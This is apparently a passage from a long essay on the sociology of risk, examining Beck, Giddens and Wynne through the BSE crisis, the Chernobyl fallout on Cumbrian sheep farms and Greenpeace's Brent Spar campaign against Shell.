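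Gummer later told the public inquiry that his personal test was whether he would be entirely happy for his own children to eat something. According to The Independent, he also said that in 1990 he had heard no scientific evidence to support a ban on offal such as spinal cord. His own ministry had been enforcing that ban for six months. There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but his confidence came from his advisers, so the hamburger added no evidence to their advice. Beck used such scenes to illustrate what he called the irony of the promise of security. When a minister guarantees that food is absolutely safe, any later doubt about its safety becomes a broken promise.

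The reassurance also weakened the precautions. Slaughterhouse workers had to remove the spinal cord from each carcass, and inspectors had to check that they had. The BSE Inquiry (2000), chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, found that the government had not told the people enforcing the measures that BSE might be a risk to humans. A few centimetres of cord left on a carcass look like a minor breach of the rules to someone who has heard that beef is safe. Unannounced inspections in 1995 found many slaughterhouses breaking the rules.

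### Acceptable levels

The feed ban failed for a related reason. Feed for pigs and poultry could still contain meat and bone meal, and mills often made it on the same machinery as cattle feed. Nobody had measured how much infected material a cow could safely eat, but officials assumed that it would take a good deal to make one ill. Experiments later showed that a gram of infected brain could be enough, and tens of thousands of cattle born after the ban developed BSE.

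Beck had criticised safe doses in *Risk Society*, although he was thinking of chemicals. To set a limit for a pesticide, toxicologists typically look for the highest daily dose that does no visible harm to rats, say 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. They divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The limit is then 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, or 3 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. Beck objected that such a limit forbids only the doses above it and permits the rest, which then officially count as harmless.

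His better argument was that regulators assess substances one by one, although people absorb them together. Suppose a person's food contains residues of ten pesticides, each legal at 30 per cent of its limit. If all ten damage the liver in the same way and their effects add up, the person is getting three times the acceptable amount.

A toxicologist would reply that three times the limit is still only a thirty-third of the dose that had no effect on the rats, and that most residues don't act in the same way. This answer is good for ten substances but weaker for hundreds, or for substances that strengthen each other's effects. Legislators have partly accepted Beck's point. A 1996 American law requires regulators to assess together pesticides that share a common mechanism, and European rules have moved in the same direction since 2005. The European Food Safety Authority published its first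 such assessments in 2020, on effects on the thyroid and the nervous system, and concluded with varying degrees of certainty that Europeans' combined exposure was below the level that calls for action. Beck was right about the flaw in the method, but correcting it has not so far revealed the widespread poisoning he suspected.

He also complained that once a substance is on sale, consumers become the test animals in an experiment whose results nobody collects. In the case of BSE, the government did collect them. After the Southwood report, it set up a unit in Edinburgh to watch for changes in the pattern of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal human brain disease, and the unit found the first victims.

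### March 1996

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons that ten young people had developed a new variant of CJD and that BSE was the most likely cause. The CJD Surveillance Unit could not trace any patient's illness to a particular meal. It relied on the patients' ages, since CJD usually affects people in their sixties, and on an unusual pattern of damage in their brains. Ministers had spent years pointing to the lack of evidence, but they were right to accept an inference from ten cases. Experiments on mice confirmed the link the following year.

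Nobody knew how many more people would die. The epidemiologist Roy Anderson and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 1996 that about 700,000 infected cattle had entered the human food supply, most of them before they showed symptoms. In 2000, Neil Ferguson and colleagues calculated that the deaths so far were compatible with a final total between 63 and 136,000. This was a clear example of what Beck meant by an incalculable hazard. But the range narrowed as years passed without a large epidemic, and the final number was close to its lower end. Beck's theory holds that more knowledge does not reliably reduce manufactured uncertainty, but in this case it did, although that knowledge came only with time.

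The state had paid farmers for sick cattle since 1988, but it set up a trust fund for human victims and their families only in 2001, after the inquiry. Farmers had an established claim when the state destroyed their property. The families would have had to prove in court which beef had infected their relatives, the same difficulty that defeated the residents of Altenstadt.

The inquiry's findings only partly support Beck. Phillips and his two colleagues concluded that the government had not lied and that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers at the expense of consumers. Officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction. The inquiry found that the object of their approach was "sedation", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times. According to the same report, quoted in The Independent, people in authority felt in their "heart of hearts" that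 it would never happen, although many of them could see objectively that it might.

None of this shows that powerful people knowingly passed a danger on to others, but Marx's mill owner didn't need bad intentions either. A ministry whose work was to help farmers sell beef had a strong incentive to believe the reassuring hypothesis, and nobody outside it had the records needed to challenge it. Beck's account seems right if relations of definition describe who could be wrong without being corrected, but too strong if they mean domination by people who know better.

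### Choosing what to fear

Shortly before the BSE crisis, a British colleague suggested to Beck that his theory had a "German taste" of security and wealth, and that Britain could not afford to be a risk society. Beck tells the story in his London lecture because BSE made the colleague look foolish, but the remark summarized a serious rival theory.

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argue that the world contains more dangers than anyone can attend to, so people choose to worry about those that fit their way of life. Douglas had studied the Lele, a people in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. They suffered from fevers, tuberculosis, leprosy and many other illnesses, but worried mostly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis, which they linked to wrongdoing by particular people. These harms were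 real, and fear of them also helped to keep order in the village.

Douglas and Wildavsky applied their theory to the United States, where fear of pollution and nuclear power grew quickly in the 1970s while life expectancy rose. Hierarchical organisations, such as armies and ministries, fear disorder and trust official experts. People who live by the market fear whatever threatens trade. Small egalitarian groups, which cannot force members to stay, hold together by seeing the outside world as corrupt. Fear of hidden, irreversible dangers from big companies helps them do this, and Douglas and Wildavsky thought this explained much of the environmental movement. They were less curious about why a company or a ministry might overlook a danger, although their theory should apply there too.

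The legal scholar Dan Kahan tested the theory in experiments, under the name cultural cognition. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman first asked about 1,500 Americans how far they favoured hierarchy or equality, and individual freedom or the community. They then introduced an invented scientist with excellent credentials and randomly assigned participants to read one of two extracts from his book. In one he called climate change an established danger, and in the other he called the evidence unsettled. Participants then judged whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

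When he warned of danger, people who favoured hierarchy and individualism were over 70 percentage points less likely than people who favoured equality and community to call him an expert. When he doubted the danger, the second group was over 50 points less likely than the first to call him one, although his qualifications were the same in both cases. These gaps compare people with clearly opposed outlooks, so the difference between two ordinary Americans would be smaller. Climate change was also already a party-political issue.

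Other evidence is weaker. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, found that scales measuring cultural outlook explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in how risky people thought things were. Kahan and another group had also run an experiment with 1,111 Americans and reported that people who are good with numbers are the most likely to misread data in favour of their politics. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a plan they had registered in advance. Their participants also misread the data this way, but there was little sign that numerical skill made it worse. So people's loyalties probably affect whom they believe, especially on subjects that already divide parties, but they don't account for most of what people fear.

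### Beck's answer

Beck agreed that culture influences which dangers people notice. But in his 1992 article on the move from industrial to risk society, he objected that Douglas and Wildavsky had ignored how the dangers themselves differ. Stone Age people could not have annihilated themselves with nuclear weapons, and a fear of demons does not have the same political consequences as a hazard created by industry.

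Cultural theory explains the years before 1996 well. It predicts that a hierarchical ministry will trust its own committee and treat outside critics as cranks, which is roughly what happened to the microbiologist Richard Lacey, who warned that BSE might kill people. It also gives a plausible reason why officials could recognise a risk without being alarmed by it. But it explains little about March 1996. After learning that ten people were ill, British shoppers of every outlook stopped buying beef within days, and European governments that agreed on little else banned its export within a week. They were responding to new information, not to a change in their way of life.

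Beck's account explains the case better overall, mainly because it focuses on what the ministry controlled: the cattle brains, the records, the membership of committees and the wording of announcements. His claim that the hazard was new in kind is less secure. Contaminated food has long killed people years later and far from its source, and scrapie is centuries old. The scale was industrial, since renderers mixed the remains of thousands of animals and mills sent the result to farms across the country.

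### The new agencies

By the time the inquiry reported, the government had already moved food safety out of the agriculture ministry and into a Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000. According to the trade publication Just Food, the agency said that it would never again withhold vital information about food risks and that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so". Its board meets in public. Just Food soon described the agency's advice as independent and straightforward, though it was early to judge. The ministry disappeared in a reorganisation in 2001. Germany separated the assessment of food risks from their management after it found BSE in its own cattle, and the European Union set up its Food Safety Authority in 2002.

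These changes answer some of Beck's questions. The body that judges whether food is safe no longer has to help farmers sell it. European law has also changed its rules on proof and now allows provisional measures while the science is uncertain, much as the inquiry recommended. Compensation has changed least, and the people harmed still have little part in writing the rules.

Regulators also still depend on companies for much of their knowledge. A firm that wants approval for a pesticide carries out or pays for most of the safety studies, much as AI developers run many of the tests on their own models. For years the European authority kept parts of such studies confidential. Campaigners sued to see the ones on the weedkiller glyphosate and won in 2019. Since March 2021 the authority has had to publish the studies early in the approval process, so that other scientists can check them before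 a decision.

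## Cumbrian sheep farmers after Chernobyl: trust in experts

Other scientists can check published safety studies, but most people who eat the food will never read one and could not judge it if they did, so they rely on strangers. The sociologist Anthony Giddens made this reliance central to his account of modern life, mainly in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) and *Modernity and Self-Identity* (1991).

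### Trust without knowledge

Giddens used the term "expert system" for a body of technical or professional knowledge that people rely on without being able to check it. One of his examples was his own house, where he went upstairs without fearing that the floor would collapse, though he knew little about how architects and builders work out what a floor can bear. He had to assume that the knowledge the architect used was sound, but he did not have to know the architect.

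Giddens defines trust as confidence in a person or system without full information. Nobody would need to trust someone whose actions were always visible and whose thinking was transparent. People constantly place this kind of trust in banks, water companies and the engineers who time traffic lights.

Most of this goes on out of sight, but lay people occasionally meet someone who represents the system, such as a doctor or a flight attendant. Giddens called these meetings access points. A flight attendant who stays cheerful in turbulence reassures passengers, although her manner is not evidence that the plane is sound. Trust is also most easily lost at access points. If a doctor makes a mistake and then dismisses the patient's complaint, the patient may stop trusting other doctors too.

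Giddens thought that trust also protected what he called ontological security, a person's basic confidence that the self and the surrounding world are stable. The psychiatrist R. D. Laing had described patients who lacked it. Giddens held that infants acquire it from carers who leave and reliably come back, and that adults maintain it through routine. Someone who seriously wondered before each meal whether it was poisoned could hardly live. Giddens therefore saw dread, more than suspicion, as the opposite of trust.

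Beck wrote mostly about how hazards affect insurers, courts and ministries, while Giddens was more interested in how they affect people's everyday decisions, such as what to eat.

### External and manufactured risk

In his 1999 BBC Reith Lecture on risk, Giddens distinguished external risk, which comes from nature or tradition, from manufactured risk, which comes from the effect of growing knowledge on the world. Manufactured risk means nearly the same as Beck's manufactured uncertainty. In an interview, *The Second Globalization Debate* (2000), Giddens said that over roughly the previous fifty years people had begun to worry less about what nature could do to them and more about what they had done to nature. Like Beck, he thought the traditional ways of calculating risk often no longer worked, and he gave BSE as one example.

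According to *The Rise of Risk*, Giddens liked to open public lectures by asking what these things had in common: mad cow disease, global warming, genetically modified crops, the collapse of Barings bank through the trader Nick Leeson, and the idea that red wine is good for you. The answer was risk. The red wine example extends the subject to private life. Giddens also included marriage, because couples can no longer copy what their parents did and have to work out for themselves what they are entering. This makes the concept broad, perhaps too broad, since the uncertainty of a modern marriage has little in common with radioactive fallout except that custom offers no guidance on either.

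He also saw more good in taking risks than Beck did. In the interview he complained that people discuss financial risk as a source of wealth but treat risks to health and the environment only as things to avoid, when scientific innovation involves both benefit and danger. He wanted the welfare state to encourage people to take chances, such as a new job, as well as compensate them for mishaps. This was close to the politics of Tony Blair, whom he advised. In a later lecture at Canterbury Christ Church University he spoke of a "high opportunity, high risk society".

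The 1999 lecture also describes a dilemma for governments. If officials warn loudly of a danger and people take precautions, little may happen, and the warning then looks like scaremongering. If officials keep quiet and the danger proves real, the public accuses them of a cover-up. In May 1986 British officials chose to reassure the public.

### Three weeks

A few days after the explosion at Chernobyl, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the passing cloud onto the hills of Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland and northern England. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. But on 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the worst-affected areas, including parts of Cumbria, which contains the Lake District. Scientists assured farmers that the ban would last about three weeks, but at the end of that time the government extended it indefinitely.

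In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne (1992), a sociologist who had helped introduce Beck's *Risk Society* to English readers, draws on in-depth interviews with Lake District hill farmers. He does not say in the article how many farmers he and his colleagues interviewed, so readers cannot check how common each opinion was, but the quotations are detailed and often funny.

The three-week forecast was based on how caesium behaves in alkaline clay, the soil in which scientists had mostly studied it. This clay binds caesium so that roots cannot take it up. New grass therefore grows clean, and a lamb gradually excretes the caesium it has already eaten. If a lamb excretes half its caesium every ten days (a figure chosen for illustration), one that starts at four times the legal limit reaches the limit after twenty days. The forecast was reasonable for clay, but the Cumbrian fells (hills) have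 acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Roots took it up, the sheep ate it again, and the lambs stayed contaminated.

It took the scientists about two years to establish this. Their earlier studies of peat had covered how it eroded and how deep substances sank into it, but not how caesium behaved in it chemically. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known better and had told the government in 1986, but that physical scientists dominated the official advice. If they remembered correctly, the failure was partly due to which experts the government listened to.

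More than 4,000 British farms were under restrictions at the time, about 500 of them in Cumbria. Within three months the restricted area in Cumbria had shrunk to a crescent of 150 farms, which were still restricted when Wynne published his article. The Food Standards Agency lifted the last controls on 1 June 2012, which by then applied to some 330 farms in north Wales and eight in Cumbria. Restrictions meant to last three weeks had lasted almost 26 years. More than half of the original caesium-137, the longer-lived form of caesium, remained. Some sheep may still have been above the old limit, but the agency judged that the dose to anyone eating them was too small to justify the controls.

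Delaying sales was expensive for hill farmers, who have to sell most of their lambs in late summer and autumn, before the lambs eat the valley pasture that the breeding ewes will need. The government let them sell contaminated sheep, provided the animals were marked and not slaughtered until their caesium levels had fallen. Prices for marked sheep collapsed, and lowland farmers bought them, waited and sold them at a profit. Scientists meanwhile advised the hill farmers to hold off selling, saying the levels would soon drop. Some who took this advice lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

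Several recommendations showed that the advisers did not understand hill farming. They told farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which one farmer said would become a desert in days. One official mentioned feeding the sheep on straw, and a farmer replied that he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at it. To test whether bentonite, a clay mineral, would lock up the caesium if spread on the fells, researchers fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of it. Farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would lose condition in pens and ruin the comparison. The researchers went ahead, but later quietly gave up the experiments for the reason the farmers had predicted.

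In Giddens's terms these were access points, and what the farmers saw there made them trust the system less. One described how officials tested 500 of his sheep in a day by holding a radiation counter against each animal's backside. On another day thirteen or fourteen failed, the tester tried those again, and the number came down to three. "It makes you wonder a bit," the farmer said. He was right to doubt the results, because retesting only the failures can lower the count but never raise it. A counter that gave a different result for about ten of those sheep on a second try may also have passed some that should have failed.

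### The plant next door

The crescent of restricted farms lay very close to Sellafield, the coastal complex where the state-owned British Nuclear Fuels reprocessed spent reactor fuel. It was called Windscale in 1957, when one of its reactors caught fire and spread caesium and iodine over much the same hills. Many farmers suspected that the caesium in their sheep came from there.

Scientists seemed to have decisive evidence of where the contamination came from. Reactor fuel produces caesium-137, which has a half-life of about thirty years, and caesium-134, which has a half-life of about two, so the ratio of the first to the second rises as the material ages. The ratio was about two to one in Chernobyl's fresh fallout and about ten to one in Sellafield's discharges, which came from fuel that had been stored for years. Scientists announced that the Cumbrian samples carried the Chernobyl "fingerprint".

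The comparison with a fingerprint was misleading, because fallout from several sources mixes. Suppose half of the caesium-137 in a patch of soil came from Chernobyl and half from the 1957 fire, whose caesium-134 had long since decayed. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 would be four to one, which is still closer to Chernobyl's ratio than to Sellafield's. Wynne reports that scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium they had observed came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So a farmer who insisted that the contamination had not come from Russia was wrong, but one who told the interviewers "I still think it was here before" was right about roughly half of it.

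The map of contamination also misled the farmers, because it seemed to point to Sellafield. Storms had dropped the fallout on wet hills, where the peat kept it available to plants. North Wales and southern Scotland, a long way from Sellafield, had restricted farms too, which a local source would not easily explain. But one farmer observed that the worst spots were where steam from the plant's cooling towers met the fells. This was reasonable, since scientists accepted that low cloud and mist deposit radioactive material directly on high ground.

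When Wynne's team asked sceptical farmers why they did not believe the isotope evidence, many began talking about the 1957 fire. The interviewers at first thought the farmers had not answered the question, then realised that the fire was their reason. The authorities had been secretive about it for thirty years, and the same sort of people were now vouching for the isotope evidence. In 1990 a television programme revealed that the reactor had also been releasing radioactivity before the fire, so the fire had been a convenient explanation for any contamination that somebody might find. Some farmers thought Chernobyl was serving the same purpose.

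The farmers asked the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food for measurements of caesium on the high fells from before 1986. The ministry first referred them to a document with only later data, and then to earlier readings from the coastal lowlands. Either it was hiding something or nobody had taken the measurements, and the farmers held both possibilities against it. The ministry's vets identified BSE in 1986, and there too the ministry held the records on which everyone else depended.

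Few of the farmers said any of this to reporters. Sellafield employed about 5,000 people, including the farmers' relatives and neighbours, who needed to believe that the plant was safe. Wynne notes that an attitude survey would have recorded many of the farmers as "don't know", although they had thought about it a great deal.

### Had people ever trusted the experts?

In a 1996 chapter, which appeared in Spanish as *¿Pueden las ovejas pastar seguras?* (2004), Wynne uses the Cumbrian case to criticise both Beck and Giddens. He accuses Giddens of assuming that lay people simply trusted experts until experts began to disagree in public. In a 1994 essay, Giddens wrote that people now have to give "active trust", choosing deliberately which authority to believe. Wynne reads Beck as saying that people trusted science until it failed to control the hazards it had created, and then felt betrayed.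 Wynne thinks there never was a time of simple trust. People had depended on experts without necessarily trusting them, and had kept their doubts to themselves because they had nothing to gain by voicing them.

He supports this with cases in which no expert had publicly questioned the official view. In 1972 a coal company's dam on Buffalo Creek in West Virginia burst and killed 125 people. The sociologist Kai Erikson found that the miners' distress predated the flood. They had long known that the company treated them badly, and they partly blamed themselves for depending on it. In Britain, a 1989 study by A. Jupp of people living near hazardous chemical plants found that most would go to the company first for information, although they ranked it lowest for trustworthiness. They believed that the company had a duty to tell them. *Risk and Trust*, a 1999 paper by Bronislaw Szerszynski, examines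 the performative side of such language, or what people do by saying it. Telling a company that one trusts it can be a way of holding it to its obligations, so a survey that counts the answer as a belief may record distrust as trust.

Wynne also cites Ian Welsh's research on the early British nuclear programme, which found public distrust and opposition well before the environmental movement of the 1970s. Wynne suggests that experts may have been able to disagree openly because a sceptical public was already willing to listen, whereas the usual account is that protests began only after activists and dissenting scientists gave people reasons to worry.

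Wynne also complains that Beck and Giddens assume lay people compare promises of safety with the results and withdraw support accordingly. The farmers did count failed predictions, but they also minded that experts treated them as ignorant of their own trade, and felt that their standing as skilled people was at risk as much as their income. An essay in Times Higher Education similarly blames the loss of trust less on the size of the hazards than on institutions that cannot frankly admit ignorance. A representative of the farmers' union told Wynne's team that a scientist who says he doesn't know might be a reason for hope.

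### What Giddens and Beck can answer

Giddens has a better reply than Wynne allows. In *The Consequences of Modernity*, he argues that trust in expert systems is often a tacit acceptance of circumstances that leave few alternatives, and that respect for technical knowledge usually comes with scepticism and reserve. People make what he calls a kind of bargain with modern institutions, which is close to dependence with private doubts. He denied that this was merely passive dependence, but Wynne's farmers were not passive either.

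Scholars still dispute whether the farmers' trust in experts changed. Giddens could cite Wynne's own account as evidence that it did. In 1957 farmers near Windscale poured away contaminated milk for weeks without any open hostility to the industry, and in 1977 they largely stayed out of a public inquiry into expanding the plant. After 1986 they argued with ministry scientists at public meetings. Wynne explains this as a small shift in a balance of loyalties that had always been uneasy. He may be right, but most of his evidence about the farmers' earlier doubts comes from interviews held after the ban, and people who feel cheated tend to remember having doubted all along. Welsh's research is more useful because it deals with the earlier period directly, though it shows only that distrust existed, not how widespread it was. It seems safest to say that open distrust grew, while the earlier level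 of private distrust is largely unknown. The growth of open distrust is still a large change for a ministry, which has to deal with what people say and do.

Beck came much closer to Wynne in his 2006 London lecture, where he described "tragic individualization". Experts, governments and companies fail to control the new hazards, so individuals have to cope alone. They have good reason to distrust these institutions but still need them to identify dangers that their own senses cannot detect. In Beck's words, the individual "cannot, yet must trust" the expert systems. His example is genetically modified food, where governments leave the decision to the "responsible consumer", who has no way of knowing the long-term effects.

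Much of Beck's account fits the farmers. They disbelieved the ministry, but they could not detect caesium themselves, however skilled they were with sheep, and could not sell a lamb until the ministry's tester had passed it. Beck treats this dependence on distrusted experts as new, but Buffalo Creek suggests that it is older, at least among people who depend on a single powerful employer. His idea of individualization is an even poorer fit. It suits his example of the lonely supermarket shopper better than the farmers, who had families, neighbours, a union and a craft passed down through generations. Wynne argues that these ties shaped what they believed and what they would say aloud.

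A hostile reviewer, in Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, found the results of a book modelled on Wynne's study "hardly surprising", since it showed that local people had trouble understanding science and distrusted experts. The reviewer overlooked the bentonite trials, where the farmers understood something the scientists did not. In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans set a more useful limit on how far the Cumbrian case applies to other people. They argued that the farmers were specialists in sheep who lacked certificates, not lay people. The ministry should therefore have consulted them about grazing, pens and straw, as it would have consulted any other expert. This does not mean that their opinion of the isotope ratios deserved the same weight, or that people with no such experience should have an equal say on technical questions.

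Beck's claim that people who distrust expert systems "have nothing else instead" is also too strong. Residents near Sellafield noticed what seemed to be too many cases of childhood leukaemia, but the plant's operator and the health authorities rejected the idea. Environmental groups hired a researcher, who asked for the health authority's figures but could not get them. A television documentary took up the story in 1983, and an official inquiry under Sir Douglas Black then confirmed the excess, though not its cause. Wynne remarks that later accounts usually credited the discovery to Black's committee. The residents needed experts to prove their point but did not have to rely on the official ones.

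## Brent Spar: politics outside parliament

In 1995 the environmental organisation Greenpeace also took its own measurements to challenge official ones, on an oil platform in the North Sea, and got them badly wrong. It still won the dispute. Shell, the oil company that owned the platform, gave up its plan to sink it, even though the British government had supported the plan until then.

The Brent Spar was a floating storage tank, 147 metres tall, where Shell had kept oil for tankers to collect. A pipeline made it redundant, and Shell took it out of service in 1991. The company proposed to sink it in more than 2,000 metres of water, west of Scotland. Fisheries Research Services, a British government laboratory, had surveyed possible sites with Shell and found little difference between three of them. Britain then notified the other states in the convention that protects the north-east Atlantic.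 None replied within 60 days, according to Times Higher Education, so the government issued the licence.

The fullest chronology of what followed is in *Brent Spar und die Folgen* (Koch, Krüger and colleagues, 2005), a brochure that Greenpeace Germany published, so it is not neutral. Twelve activists climbed onto the platform on 30 April. Shell's German headquarters learned of the occupation from journalists, and its chairman, Peter Duncan, later said that he learned of the plan to sink the platform "more or less" from television. On 23 May Shell employees and police removed the occupiers. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, spoke out against the sinking the same day, and the next day the youth wing of her Christian Democrats in North Rhine-Westphalia called for a boycott of Shell.

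The boycott was easy to join because Shell had about 1,700 filling stations in Germany but only 13 per cent of the market, so drivers could go to a competitor. In a poll that Greenpeace commissioned, three quarters of Germans said they were willing to do so. Politicians of every party, Protestant church leaders and the head of the metalworkers' union opposed the sinking, and some public offices told their staff not to fill up at Shell. Some leaseholders complained of losing up to half their turnover, though Reuters Events puts the fall in Shell's German sales at 20 per cent. According to the historian Hacke (2023), attackers damaged fifty German stations, two of them with fire-bombs. Greenpeace condemned the violence.

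In mid-June Chancellor Helmut Kohl raised the matter with the British prime minister, John Major, at a summit in Canada, but Major stood by the plan. On 20 June Shell, which was already towing the platform to the disposal site, abandoned the plan while Major was still defending it in the House of Commons, and he called the company "wimps".

### Decisions without a vote

Beck had described this kind of politics nine years earlier. In *Risk Society* he argues that industrial society split each citizen into a voter, who takes part in politics, and an employee, investor or business owner, whose pursuit of private interests counts as non-political. But decisions by boards and laboratories can alter daily life more than most laws do. Medicine was one of his main examples. Doctors developed in-vitro fertilisation, and the first child conceived this way was born in 1978, before parliaments had seriously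 discussed what it would mean for families.

Beck thought voters had accepted this because technical progress seemed to make everyone better off. Their faith in progress served as advance consent to consequences that nobody had named. "Progress replaces voting," he wrote. Once those consequences include serious hazards, people withdraw their consent, and a firm has to defend in public a decision that nobody elected it to make. Beck called this area between politics and private business sub-politics. He joked that the devil of the economy has to sprinkle himself with holy water there. Two months before the occupation, German Shell began an advertising campaign about its social and environmental commitment. It dropped the campaign on 15 June.

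Beck also used the word for how citizens respond. He thought they acted outside parliament because democracy had succeeded. People who have won the rights to sue, publish and organise use them between elections too, although governments still behave like what he called a democratic monarchy, in which voters choose a ruler and then obey. These rights reinforce each other. A protest gives newspapers a story, and Beck remarked that officials often ignored expensive studies they had commissioned until television or a mass-circulation paper reported on them. Courts also gain influence, since judges have to decide between experts who contradict each other. Parliament keeps its formal powers, but more and more politics takes place outside it.

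In *World Risk Society*, Beck looked back on the boycott with obvious pleasure, especially at the sight of motorists uniting against the oil industry. He compared a purchase to a ballot paper that consumers can use whenever they like. The alliance between Greenpeace and a head of government seemed new to him, and he described it as David joining forces with Goliath rather than simply beating him. He saw the same alliance later in 1995, when protesters tried to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific.

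Koch and colleagues counted 5,310 articles in the German press that mentioned Greenpeace's campaign against the French nuclear tests, compared with 2,238 for Brent Spar. France nevertheless exploded the first bomb in the series on 5 September. It eventually carried out six of the eight tests it had planned, so the protests may have had some effect. But consumers could only boycott products like French wine, whose producers do not decide on nuclear tests. A purchase works as a vote only when the decision-maker sells the public something that people can easily buy elsewhere. Many of the hazards that worried Beck come from states, or from firms that sell only to other firms.

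### Counting the oil

The dispute over what was inside the platform illustrates what Beck called reflexive scientization, the stage at which science has to deal with problems it has caused and opponents challenge it by scientific means. In an earlier stage, he argued, scientists blamed problems on nature and ignorance. They doubted everything among themselves but presented their results to outsiders as certain, because clients pay for knowledge, not doubt. If an application went wrong, they treated the failure as a reason for more research.

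The arrangement breaks down when one discipline starts investigating the damage done by another, as when biologists study the effects of the chemists' pesticides. Arguments that scientists used to have in private become public, and people who oppose a project can find experts of their own. They also come to need those experts, because traces of poison, unlike a threatened wood, can be detected only in a laboratory. Beck thought this dependence on science made some of its critics especially bitter. He also expected criticism to make science grow, because each accusation creates work for more scientists.

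Greenpeace began with Shell's figures of about 100 tonnes of oily sludge containing heavy metals and 30 tonnes of slightly radioactive salt deposits. It objected that nobody independent had checked them, and the occupiers took samples from the storage tanks. On 16 June, Greenpeace in Britain announced that the platform might contain 5,500 tonnes of oil.

In September its director, Peter Melchett, wrote to the chairman of Shell UK to apologise. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995), he explained that sludge had blocked the vent pipes of two tanks, so the activists could not sample them. At another tank they had mistakenly sampled an inlet instead of the tank itself. Melchett still maintained that Shell's scientific case for sinking the platform was fundamentally flawed.

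Shell paid the Norwegian certification company Det Norske Veritas (DNV) £200,000 to make an independent inventory. The Independent's *'Glaring error' on Brent Spar toxic waste* reported the results in October. DNV estimated that 74 to 103 tonnes of oil were on board. Shell's figure of 53 tonnes was between a quarter and a half too low, while Greenpeace's was more than fifty times too high. Shell had also assumed that there were fewer than 20 grams of PCBs, a group of toxic and very persistent chemicals once common in electrical equipment. DNV thought the light fittings could contain up to eight kilograms, although it had not yet confirmed this.

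Shell replied that even if it had underestimated the pollutants tenfold, sinking them at that depth would not have done significant harm. Greenpeace's estimate was about a hundred times Shell's, well beyond this margin, but Shell's proved much more accurate.

The whole campaign does not seem to have rested on the false figure of 5,500 tonnes of oil, although many journalists later concluded that it had. Koch and colleagues examined 1,054 German press reports on Brent Spar from the week of Shell's retreat and found only 37 that mentioned the figure, and the boycott had started in May. Their count covers only what newspapers printed, and Melchett had also sent an estimate of the oil to Shell UK's board on 19 June, the day before Shell gave up. But the directors had little reason to believe his figure over their own.

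The mistake cost Greenpeace support, particularly in Britain. Hacke quotes the political scientist Grant Jordan, who judged that Greenpeace had damaged its own image more than Shell's. Greenpeace now has two independent laboratories check its results before it publishes them, so criticism has made it more scientific, much as Beck would have expected.

Yet science mattered less to the boycott than his account suggests. Greenpeace's main argument was that the sea is not a dustbin, which people could accept without scientific evidence. Germans who would not leave an old car in the woods did not see why Shell should leave an old platform in the sea. In its *Brent Spar Dossier*, Shell says that independent scientists supported its plan but concedes that it did not win public acceptance. The scientists had mostly considered whether sinking one platform would do much harm, while Greenpeace also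 worried that a few hundred more would follow. It had some reason to worry, since letters from 1994 show, according to Koch and colleagues, that the British government wanted Brent Spar to set a precedent for disposal at sea.

It is less clear whether the environment gained from Shell's change of plan. In 1997 DNV compared the options and found that sinking was the simplest and cheapest, but that disposal on land would save energy and cause less pollution. Shell decided in 1998 to cut the platform up and use parts of the hull as the base of a Norwegian quay. It called this the "Best Practicable Environmental Option", the same term it had used to justify sinking the platform three years earlier. It expected to pay about £25 million, compared with £20 million for sinking. According to edie's *Shell questions the environmental and financial costs of dismantling Brent Spar*, the work cost £41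 million and used more energy than it saved. The energy argument for land disposal was therefore weaker than DNV's forecast had suggested, but this does not affect the protesters' objection to the precedent that sinking would have set.

### An unelected veto

The British government was elected, the licence it gave Shell was lawful, and other governments had been given a chance to object. Greenpeace was funded by donors, and nobody had elected it. After Shell backed down, politicians and journalists asked who had given Greenpeace the right to overturn the decision.

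Koch and colleagues quote a reply that the political scientist Marianne Beisheim published in 1997. She pointed out that Greenpeace had not made a binding decision. The licence permitted Shell to sink the platform but did not require it to, and was still valid after Shell changed its mind. In her view, a group has no legitimacy problem if it only presses its interests within the law and cannot make rules for everybody.

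Greenpeace did not stay within the law, though. Its activists ignored an injunction to leave the platform and occupied it again after the police removed them. Beisheim's defence would also protect Shell, whose board makes no binding rules either. Beck's complaint was that a company can shape other people's lives without making rules for them, and if that is a reason to ask firms for a mandate, it is a reason to ask Greenpeace for one too. The better defence is that Greenpeace could occupy a platform but could not make anyone boycott Shell. The boycott needed many people to agree with it, and each of them could stop at any time. But unlike an election, it excluded people without cars and gave the most influence to those who bought the most petrol.

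Sub-politics put the disposal of oil platforms on the agenda, but elected governments eventually settled it through a treaty body with a proper mandate. In June 1995 most members of the Atlantic convention agreed to a moratorium on sinking platforms, but Britain and Norway refused to be bound by it. By July 1998, however, the British government was committed to bringing disused installations ashore wherever this was safe and practicable, according to Hansard (1998). That month ministers met at Sintra in Portugal under the convention's commission, OSPAR, and prohibited "the dumping, and the leaving wholly or partly in place" of such installations (OSPAR, 1998). The ban allows exceptions for the heaviest platforms, including the footings of large steel ones, if the state concerned issues a permit.

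The boycott was also selective. Esso owned half the platform but largely escaped the protests, and some drivers who avoided Shell presumably filled up at Esso. German leaseholders, who had no say in the plan, bore much of the loss. In 1996 and 1997 Greenpeace examined the seabed around working platforms and found it black and stinking, without the animals that usually live there. This routine pollution never provoked a comparable boycott.

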